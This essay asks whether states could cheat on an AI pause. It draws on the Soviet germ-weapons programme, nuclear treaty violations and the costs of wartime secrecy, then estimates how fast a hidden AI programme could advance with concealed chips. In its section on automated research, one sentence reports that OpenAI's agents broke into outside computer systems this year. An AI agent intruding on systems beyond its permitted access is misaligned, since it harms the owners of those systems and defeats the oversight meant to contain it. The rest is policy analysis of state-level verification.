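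False reassurance could have been more harmful. A government that believed the convention was working might have neglected vaccines, protective equipment and intelligence. Kissinger's order to the CIA limited that risk but could not remove it, because the agency had to find the programme before anyone could prepare for the weapons.

A harsher judgement is that the world was lucky. The Sverdlovsk leak involved at most about a gram of spores, and the wind carried them across the southern edge of the city. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, but the Soviet programme also worked with smallpox and plague, which do. Commanders never fought a war in which they had reason to use these weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed before the weapons could spread. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports continuing worries about the security of Russian germ collections and other countries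 recruiting former weapons scientists. Leitenberg says virtually no proliferation took place, but nobody could have counted on this in 1991.

Soviet germ weapons were a real danger, but the United States would not have removed it by refusing to sign the convention. The Soviet laboratories would still have existed, and an American offensive programme would have added another possible source of accidents. The argument from luck shows that the convention failed to protect people from Soviet germ weapons, but not that the United States would have been safer outside it.

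An AI agreement could hurt the honest party much more than the germ weapons treaty. In 1969 the United States gave up weapons it thought it could do without and relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Under an AI pause, it would give up work that many officials consider decisive, and some hawks expect superintelligence to defeat the nuclear deterrent itself. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a government can cheat on a large scale for years without others being able to prove it, but much weaker evidence that complying leaves a state worse off.

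### How often states break arms agreements

NIPP claims that authoritarian states hostile to the West "typically violate" restrictions that become inconvenient. The Soviet programme fits that description, but a case chosen because a violation occurred cannot show how often states cheat. NIPP's earlier study of compliance has the same limitation, since all four of its cases concern accused violators. A reliable estimate would also have to include agreements that states kept.

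Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, and none from the following decade. These figures show that governments often sign agreements they cannot check, but not how often anyone broke them.

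Political scientists have found that states generally comply with treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that violations are infrequent but doubt that this is very reassuring. They give the analogy of a school board member who sees that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments may likewise choose treaties that require little more than they had already planned to do.

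Downs and colleagues call the size of that change a treaty's depth. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. Even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating if the cut is more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

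Several Cold War agreements were shallow by this measure. The first SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it stood, and the second would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues note that the Washington naval treaty was among the most ambitious arms agreements and had the most compliance problems. The large nuclear and conventional cuts around 1990 are harder to classify, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might have made many of them anyway.

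The Biological Weapons Convention was deeper for the Soviet Union than for the United States, because it required the Soviet Union to abandon a programme it was about to expand, while the United States had already decided to do what the treaty required. The Soviet Union was the one that cheated, as the theory would predict. A serious AI pause would be deep for both Washington and Beijing, so a good record of compliance with easier treaties would be a poor guide to how either would behave.

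Compliance records also leave out violations that nobody has discovered. If 20 per cent of a treaty's members cheat and others catch a quarter of them, the record will show a violation rate of 5 per cent. A researcher compiling such a record in 1988 might have listed Soviet germ weapons as an unproven accusation. Mistaken accusations, such as the claim that Iraq still had large stockpiles in 2003, inflate the recorded rate. But under an agreement without inspections, missed violations are probably the larger problem.

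### What the nuclear treaty's record shows

Free Beacon lists North Korea and Pakistan as states that the Nonproliferation Treaty failed to deter. Pakistan never joined the treaty, so its bomb shows only that a treaty does little about countries outside it, not whether a country that signed would cheat. Countries outside an AI agreement would matter if one of them had the chips and researchers to compete with the United States and China.

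The count of four new nuclear states is also misleading. By most accounts, Israel had assembled its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. South Africa built six weapons outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

The relevant evidence comes from states that cheated while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the treaty's non-nuclear members, has reported six of them for breaking their safeguards agreements.

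| Member | What it concealed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A large weapons programme | Inspectors uncovered and dismantled it after the 1991 war |
| Romania | A small plutonium experiment | A new government disclosed it in 1992 |
| North Korea | Plutonium production | Withdrew in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a weapon design | Gave them up after a deal in 2003 |
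| Iran | Enrichment and other nuclear work | No known weapon |
| Syria | A probable reactor | Israel destroyed it in 2007 |

Six of roughly 190 members is about 3 per cent, but that rate has the problems Downs and colleagues describe. Most members have never had the means or the desire to build a bomb. If American security guarantees kept many allies from building one, as Free Beacon argues, their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, but they also gave up little by signing.

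Only one of the six is known to have obtained a weapon, a much better record than the germ-weapons convention has against its most important violator. Inspections helped, as did war, sabotage, sanctions and bargaining. South Korea has the strongest complaint, because it kept its promise while North Korea cheated and then built an arsenal. Free Beacon reports that an overwhelming majority of South Koreans now want nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, so South Korea could still leave and build its own, though it would start decades behind the North.

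Known violations may also weaken a treaty for its other members. Kaplow (2013) argues that members use a treaty's record to judge how well it will work in future, and that the record influences them most when each member's restraint depends on restraint by the others. A US-China agreement on AI would depend almost entirely on this kind of reciprocity, and neither side could treat a violation by the other as a minor exception.

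Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared, while secret work went on elsewhere at the site. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access and more information in countries that accept it. Inspectors who could visit only the data centres that a government had declared could similarly miss secret AI work elsewhere.

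## What secrecy costs research and weapons programmes

Iraq hid its uranium enrichment work from international inspectors for most of the 1980s. When war stopped the programme in 1991, it had made only about half a per cent of the material it needed for one bomb. A state can therefore cheat undetected and still make little progress. Premise 4, that secret work would get far enough to matter, depends partly on how much secrecy slows the work.

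### How hiding slows the work

Scientists learn a great deal of unwritten knowledge from their colleagues. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet germ-weapons scientists, gives an example in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the 1970s the Soviet Union founded a virus institute called Vector and staffed it with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. The virologists needed about five years of practice before they could do weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute were teaching them. The Americans, who had started with nobody to teach them, told her they had needed about two decades.

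Secrecy obstructs this kind of teaching. Many Soviet germ-weapons institutes gave scientists little chance to pass on practical knowledge, even to colleagues in the same institute. The Arms Control Association says the government arranged this mainly to keep the weapons programme secret. Some managers relaxed the rules. One former director said he had kept politics out of his institute and encouraged his staff to solve problems together.

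People may also work worse when they don't know what the work is for. At Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, the army had young technicians running calculations on punched-card machines without telling them why. The physicist Richard Feynman got permission to tell them. He recalled that the group had solved three problems in the nine months before, and then solved nine in three months. He told this story decades afterwards, and the group had also reorganised its work, so the ninefold increase in speed does not measure the effect of secrecy alone. But some of the improvements were the technicians' own ideas, which they could hardly have had without knowing what the calculations were for.

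A secret programme has fewer people to choose from, and its managers may value loyalty above skill. Iraq's germ-weapons programme began with reasonably good scientists but soon replaced them with Ba'ath Party loyalists, according to a review by the political scientist Jacques Hymans in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). Scientists who cannot publish also have a reason to leave. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers moved to the West, where they had better career prospects, while Tito was trying to build a bomb.

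Mistakes last longer when outsiders cannot criticise the work. Around 1950 the Argentine president Juan Perón paid an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, to build a secretive fusion laboratory on an island. Richter had never published a peer-reviewed paper. He reported success and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his experiment, as Hymans recounts. The error was exposed soon after the announcement. If Perón had kept the result secret, he might have kept funding the laboratory for much longer.

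Subordinates can also exploit the lack of checking. Soviet germ-weapons staff sometimes faked results, and others carried out orders they knew were not feasible. In Iraq and Libya, scientists who feared their rulers gave them unrealistic timetables for building a nuclear bomb. A leader who starts a secret programme may therefore have a poor idea of how far it has progressed.

Secrecy also makes supplies harder to buy, because buyers have to split orders and invent reasons for them. Managers may choose an inconspicuous site over a larger or better-connected one that would suit the work better. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, moved its germ-weapons work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security and lost practical know-how in the move. Some staff must also spend their time maintaining the cover story. Biopreparat, for example, made real vaccines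 as cover.

### Bad management or secrecy?

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that hiding a programme further restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. Her 2014 book of the same name draws on more than a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan. It compares the large American and Soviet germ-weapons programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, examining internal factors such as how managers organised the work and external ones such as foreign help and political priority. She concludes that staying covert after 1972 made the Soviet programme much more expensive and its science worse.

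Her comparison supports the claim that secrecy does harm but cannot show how much, because the covert programmes had other handicaps. The smaller ones suffered from fear, delusional leaders and a shortage of skilled staff. The American programme broke no treaty and could recruit from the best universities, yet after almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. Low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisation seem to have been enough to hold it back, which also makes it harder to blame secrecy for the covert programmes' problems.

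Hymans, reviewing Ouagrham-Gormley's book in Eden and colleagues, objects that it never defines success. South Africa's programme failed as a source of weapons for war, but it succeeded at its main task, making poisons that death squads used for assassinations. He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation protected scientists from interference by Moscow. If so, dispersing the work among many sites helped the programme as well as hindered it.

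Hymans's 2012 book on nuclear weapons, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, covers 17 projects in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review, all seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in an average of seven years. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took an average of 17 years, although much of the science was by then public.

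Hymans blames management for the slowdown. Scientists mostly controlled their own work in the early projects, while many later ones were run under dictators who interfered. China tested a bomb nine years after it started, three years ahead of schedule, because the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, deferred to his experts and shielded them from Mao. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) similarly concludes that bomb projects do best with high priority, gifted managers and politicians who leave them alone. Libya, which had none of these, bought a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant on the black market, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

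Hymans gives the Nonproliferation Treaty only a little credit for the slowdown, since its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before. This shows that inspectors rarely stopped anyone. But hiding could still be expensive, because a government that fears exposure will spend heavily on precautions even against weak inspectors, as Iraq did.

Secrecy still probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two periods. The early projects were secret too. Israel, one of the seven that succeeded, misled even the United States about its reactor at Dimona. Of the three countries that succeeded later (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), only North Korea broke a treaty promise.

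### Secret patents in wartime America

The best statistical evidence on how secrecy affects invention comes from the United States. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 patent applications, including ones for radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted almost all of the orders when the war ended. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the sudden start and end of the policy to study its effects.

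Companies that received the wartime secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. This suggests that inventors avoid fields where the government might keep their work secret. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to sell and led to fewer later inventions that built on them, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper. The orders did seem to keep the technology hidden, as the government intended.

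ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations from later patents than secret patents filed in 1940 did. Inventions from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and those from 1945 for only months, so longer secrecy was associated with fewer citations.

That loss is modest, but a secret weapons programme suffers a different one. Citations measure how much other inventors used an idea once they could see it, not whether the engineers who developed radar in secret worked more slowly than they would have in the open. The figure is most relevant to the improvements a programme loses from outsiders when it shares nothing with them.

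### Iraq's choice of an obsolete method

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. In electromagnetic separation, engineers fire a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms bend more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States used this method for its first uranium bomb and then gave it up because other methods were far cheaper.

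Iraq adopted electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), a method of enriching uranium, after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. According to *EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, the method appealed to Iraq because most of the science was unclassified, Iraqi industry could hope to make the equipment, and no country's export controls covered the main parts. The project's leader, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, had also worked with accelerators and large magnets in Europe.

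Iraq probably chose the method partly because it was easy to hide, although these reasons do not prove it. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, who took part in the inspections after the war, reports that Iraq rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it could not buy the supplies without attracting attention. *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a political decision after the Israeli raid to take the programme underground. The concealment worked. Foreign experts had dismissed the method as impractical, and some still found Iraq's use of it hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the evidence.

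Secrecy made ordinary tasks harder for Iraq's nuclear programme. The production plant at Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 special power supplies, and the Iraqis feared that ordering so many would alarm foreign governments. They bought about 40 from seven companies, with a cover story for each small order, then copied some of them. They bought second-best graphite because the best grade required export permits. They ordered iron for the magnets from Europe in rough shapes and finished it in Iraq. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings, believing they were for heavy military equipment. The nuclear engineers could speak to the builders only through another engineer, until one of them posed as the construction supervisor to save time.

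Estimates of what Iraq spent on its nuclear weapons programme differ widely. Hymans puts it at roughly $1 billion. Davis and Kay put the whole programme at $5–10 billion, with a staff of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. FAS gives $4–8 billion for the electromagnetic plants, in a passage that compares them with the American plants of the Second World War.

Iraq produced very little enriched uranium. Davis and Kay give Tarmiya's production as about 600 grams at 4 per cent enrichment. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that Iraq declared more, with 640 grams at 7.2 per cent from Tuwaitha and about 685 grams at 3 per cent from Tarmiya. Those larger amounts contained only 67 grams of uranium-235, while Davis and Kay's estimates imply that a bomb would have needed about 13.5 kilograms.

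Secrecy explains only part of this. Iraq had been installing the large separators at Tarmiya for only a year, and eight of a planned 70 were running. In one of them, engineering problems meant that the parts that produced the beam worked 15 to 25 per cent of the time, instead of the 55 per cent the design called for. Hymans adds that Saddam Hussein's distrustful management wore down his scientists.

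Iraq may not have been far from a bomb, despite the small output. Davis and Kay thought it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers, who met in April 1992, reportedly thought bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years. Hymans doubts that the programme was close at all. If either of the first two judgements is right, secrecy and mismanagement had made the work slow and expensive but might not have stopped it.

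### Why the Manhattan Project was fast

The American bomb project was secret, enormous and fast. The army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. By then the project had spent about $2 billion, and at its peak it employed more than 120,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Its electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used the enrichment method that Iraq later copied. Builders broke ground there in February 1943, and within two and a half years the plant had produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, with other plants doing some of the early enrichment.

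The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that secret research need not be slow. A government that wants something badly enough can make up for much of what is lost to secrecy. When the planners did not know which way of making bomb material would work, they paid for several at once. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind its magnets. Many of the world's best physicists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

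A treaty violator could perhaps match the Manhattan Project's funding and priority, but not the conditions that kept it secret. Secret factories did not seem odd in wartime. Newspapers cooperated with censors, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Germany and Japan could not photograph the sites in Tennessee, and no inspector had a right to visit. Today, a project that built whole towns and used a noticeable share of the country's electricity would be hard to hide from satellites, so a violator might have to give up the scale that made the Manhattan Project fast.

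The Manhattan Project also relaxed its secrecy where secrecy most hindered the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what he needed for his own job. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that its scientists be able to discuss the whole problem with one another, behind a fence on a remote plateau. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

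Moscow knew of the American atomic bomb project years before the first test. In the spring of 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies were already supplying reports from Britain. If the United States had promised the Soviet Union not to build a bomb, the Soviets would have learned of the violation just as early.

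### Hiding the details and hiding the programme

A state that secretly breaks a promise not to do certain work has to hide that the work exists. This is harder than hiding the content of the work, which companies and armed forces do every day while still getting a lot done. A chip designer guards its blueprints, but everyone knows the company exists, so it can advertise jobs, order equipment in its own name and learn from its customers' complaints.

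| Task | Hiding the content | Hiding the existence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Advertise the job and withhold the details | Approach people privately and explain where they have gone |
| Buying equipment | Order openly, with confidentiality terms | Split orders and give false purposes |
| Choosing a site | Pick the best one and guard it | Pick one that nobody will notice or question |
| Finding mistakes | Use auditors, customers and rivals' products | Rely on insiders |
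| If somebody talks | Some details get out | The whole programme may be exposed |

Armed forces sometimes hide a programme's existence too. The United States ordered the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1978, flew it in 1981 and did not admit to having it until 1988. The pilots had to fly at night from a remote base in Nevada, and the unit kept ordinary attack jets as a cover. These measures were a nuisance but did not stop the aircraft from entering service. Lockheed, which built it, was already a large aircraft company, so its hiring and purchases needed no special explanation.

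Hiding a forbidden project inside a large, permitted organisation may be the cheapest way to cheat. The project can share the organisation's staff, suppliers and buildings, and most of what outsiders see has an innocent purpose. The Soviet Union hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat in this way. How much secrecy costs a violator therefore depends partly on what the agreement still allows. A state that is allowed to keep large laboratories for permitted work has much less to hide than one that has closed them.

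### How large the cost might be

Most of the evidence suggests that secrecy slows research, but nobody has compared the same programme hidden and in the open. That comparison would measure the hidden pace, meaning a secret programme's speed as a fraction of its speed in the open. The three later nuclear projects that succeeded took 2.4 times as long as the early ones, or about 41 per cent of the early pace. That figure probably overstates how much secrecy slows work, since it includes the effects of bad management and the early projects were secret too. But it also leaves out the projects that never finished. The Manhattan Project suggests that a rich and determined state might lose very little speed, at least if it has no inspectors to avoid.

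A capable government working in secret might therefore move at anywhere from somewhat under half its open speed to nearly full speed. This range is a judgement based on a few very different cases, and a particular programme could fall outside it. The cases are also a biased sample, because a programme that hid well and worked efficiently may never have come to light. The range does not transfer directly to AI, because enriching uranium and growing anthrax depend on bulky plants or delicate laboratory skills in ways that writing software does not.

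Slower work also gives others more time to discover a secret programme. Suppose a programme would take two years in the open. If it kept up that speed in secret, it would have a 71 per cent chance of discovery at the 5 per cent monthly risk used earlier as an illustration. At 41 per cent of the speed, it would take almost five years, and the chance would rise to 95 per cent. If the monthly risk were only 0.4 per cent, the figure suggested by the Soviet germ-weapons programme, the delay would raise the chance of discovery from 9 to 21 per cent. A government facing that lower risk could accept the delay, especially if its rival had stopped work altogether.

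## How far a hidden AI programme could get

A secret AI programme would need a lot of chips, which use power and give off heat, but no uranium or fermentation tanks. Its progress would depend mostly on how many chips it could run without anyone noticing. It could hide its researchers, data and spending more easily than its chips, and AI systems may soon do some of the researchers' work.

### Chips and power

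Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest open sites are far bigger. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second with about 946. Epoch expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

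Power is a poor measure of computing capacity, because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, more than any other site, and it would use about 0.86 kilowatts for each one. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. The table uses these ratios to convert the concealable range into power.

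| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of Colossus 2 | Power with chips like those at Colossus 2 | Power with chips like those at Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 9 MW | 21 MW |
| 55,000 | 5% | 47 MW | 115 MW |
| 100,000 | 9% | 86 MW | 210 MW |

A hidden site that relied on Huawei chips would need more than twice the power and give off more than twice the heat. Money would be less of an obstacle. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion. At the same price per H100-equivalent, 55,000 would cost about $4.3 billion, which either government could afford.

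A site at the top of the concealable range could still do serious work. Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the size of the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. H100s were not yet widely available. If the chips were A100s, they were equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, using Aschenbrenner's ratio of three A100s to one H100. In that case, even a site at the bottom of the range could train a model like GPT-4.

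The Chinese company Meituan claims it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a claim to test. If it is true and each chip was about as fast as Huawei's 910B, Meituan used the equivalent of roughly 17,000 H100s.

China could probably get enough chips without declaring them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. But those smugglers only had to evade export controls, whereas a treaty violator would also have to house and power the chips for years while inspectors looked for them.

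Adding to the hidden stock later would be harder. Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made. Chinese chips also come with unstable and poorly documented software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A government that planned to cheat would therefore do best to stockpile Western chips before the agreement began.

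### People, experiments, data and money

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that frontier companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year. A secret programme could not recruit openly on that scale. One verification proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor where AI researchers work, but a cheater could keep the researchers at a permitted laboratory and give some of them a second, secret job.

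Most of a developer's research computing goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of released models. A hidden programme can spread small experiments over several ordinary-looking sites, so they are easier to hide than one huge training run. But a programme with a twentieth of the chips can test far fewer ideas and has to choose them more carefully.

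Data is a smaller problem. Public text and code would remain available, and a state could add its own records. But the programme would lose what open developers learn from millions of users, who quickly find the tasks a model fails at.

A hidden programme would also lose revenue. Developers that operate openly pay for growth with money from investors and customers, while a hidden programme would have to ask the state for more each year without a product to justify the increase. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future in which China's strongest model stays inside laboratories and ministries and the public hears only rumours of it. A government could run such a programme, but probably could not make it grow as fast as the commercial industry has.

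### Estimating the hidden pace

A simple formula for the hidden pace, or secret speed as a fraction of open speed, is

hidden pace = *c*^*a* × (1 − *s*)

where *c* is the programme's share of the computing capacity it would have in the open, *a* measures how strongly progress depends on capacity, and *s* is the speed lost to secrecy itself. Suppose, as an illustration, that *c* is 5 per cent, *a* is 0.5 (so progress grows with the square root of capacity) and *s* is 30 per cent. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, and 70 per cent of that is about 16 per cent. In a year the programme would make as much progress as an open one makes in just under two months.

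The next table changes one assumption at a time, then combines the most and least favourable values. The 59 per cent penalty comes from the slower nuclear projects after 1970. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate is that China could divert 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The 280,000-chip case applies that share to the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counts and treats each chip as one H100-equivalent.

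| Assumption changed | Hidden pace |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 7% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 21% |
| 280,000 H100-equivalents | 35% |
| *a* = 0.3 | 28% |
| *a* = 0.7 | 9% |
| No secrecy penalty | 22% |
| Secrecy penalty of 59% | 9% |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, *a* = 0.3, no penalty | 49% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, *a* = 0.7, penalty of 59% | 2% |

These figures compare the hidden site with Colossus 2 alone. An open developer may use several large sites, as Anthropic does, which would make the hidden share smaller. But an open developer uses much of its capacity to serve customers, and a hidden programme would have no customers.

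#### Is the square root reasonable?

Nobody has measured *a* directly, but Cunningham and colleagues describe an indirect method. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in any input raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If computing took the other two-thirds and experiments used 90 per cent of that computing, experimental computing had a share of about 60 per cent, which suggests an *a* of about 0.6. But the method describes small changes around what companies actually do, so this estimate may not hold for a cut of 95 per cent.

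Duplicated work would favour the smaller programme. Researchers working in parallel repeat some of one another's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles progress, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes. Halving the effort therefore reduces progress by less than half, which would lower *a*.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether researchers can make up for missing chips. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and zero when adding more of one is useless without more of the other.

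Whitfill and Wu found that how well skilled researchers can substitute for chips depends on what they need the chips for. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they counted raw computing capacity, which means researchers could replace a good deal of hardware. But it was about zero when they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, so researchers could replace almost none of the hardware needed for those.

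The two elasticities of substitution between chips and researchers give very different results for a hidden programme. Suppose chips and researchers contribute equally in the open, and the programme keeps all its researchers but only 5 per cent of its chips. Research effort falls to 41 per cent of its open level with an elasticity of 2.58, and to 5 per cent with an elasticity of zero. The square-root assumption gives 22 per cent, before any secrecy penalty. It is a compromise, because the evidence does not show which of the two models is right.

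The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year which implies that research used closer to nine times as much computing as final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much over time.

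The example also favours the cheater by assuming that a hidden programme can keep adding chips. Open developers advance by using more computing as well as better algorithms. According to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, training computing has grown four to five times a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Measured by growth rates, algorithms therefore account for about 42 per cent of the combined gain. A hidden programme that could not add chips would gain only from algorithms, which would reduce its pace from 16 per cent to about 7 per cent.

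### How long a hidden programme would take

During a pause, the honest party stops advancing, so even slow secret work can eventually overtake it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. At 16 per cent of the normal pace, a secret Chinese programme would need about 41 months to reach an American frontier that had stopped. At 49 per cent it would need 13 months, and at 7 per cent almost eight years.

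Over 41 months, the chance of discovery would be 88 per cent at the illustrative monthly risk of 5 per cent, but only 15 per cent at the 0.4 per cent suggested by the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

A secret American programme working at 16 per cent for three years would add between five and six months to the existing lead, nearly doubling it.

### When AI does the research

In earlier secret programmes, new scientists needed years of training, managers had to trust them, and any of them might defect. Automated researchers could remove most of these problems. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, and every copy starts with the same skills. Copies need no cover story and cannot defect by walking into a foreign embassy. But they might still expose a hidden programme by breaking into outside computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did this year.

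Developers already report large gains from AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Anthropic reported a gain of about four times for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find these figures hard to interpret. The first two are self-reports, and more code does not mean proportionally more useful discoveries.

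The hidden pace is measured relative to open work, which AI assistance also speeds up, so such assistance does not automatically raise it. AI assistance particularly helps a cheater by reducing the need for trusted people. If that removed the secrecy penalty completely, the pace in the example would rise from 16 to 22 per cent. The programme would still be short of chips, and automated researchers would worsen the shortage because they run on the same chips as the experiments. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A programme with 5 per cent of the chips could run only about 5 per cent as many copies of a given model.

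#### If progress starts to feed itself

The more serious danger is that AI research reaches a point where each improvement makes the next one come faster, even without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They define it for a developer whose outside inputs stay fixed, much like a hidden programme with a fixed stock of chips.

They measure models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. By their calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since AI coding agents appeared, about three-fifths of the gain needed. Below the threshold, a programme with fixed inputs slows down over time, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the help from better models.

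That is reassuring for now, but Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain has been rising and that their model does not rule out crossing the threshold soon. A hidden programme that crossed it might begin at 16 per cent of the open pace and then speed up until it passed a rival that had stopped, in which case the table above would be a poor guide.

A shortage of chips could still prevent this. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if experiments and researchers cannot replace each other, automated researchers will eventually run out of experiments to learn from, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to become easier as knowledge grows, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The uncertainty about *a* therefore affects both how fast a hidden programme starts and whether it could take off.

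The starting date of an agreement therefore matters. If the parties stop while the feedback is weak, a hidden programme has to strengthen it with its few chips, but if they stop just short of the threshold, every cheater starts close to it.

### Smaller sites and stolen models

A programme could divide its chips among several sites. Ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would each look less unusual than one of 100,000, but each would need its own staff and power supply. If every site had an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery each month, the chance of discovering at least one would be almost 10 per cent a month, and the first discovery might lead investigators to the others.

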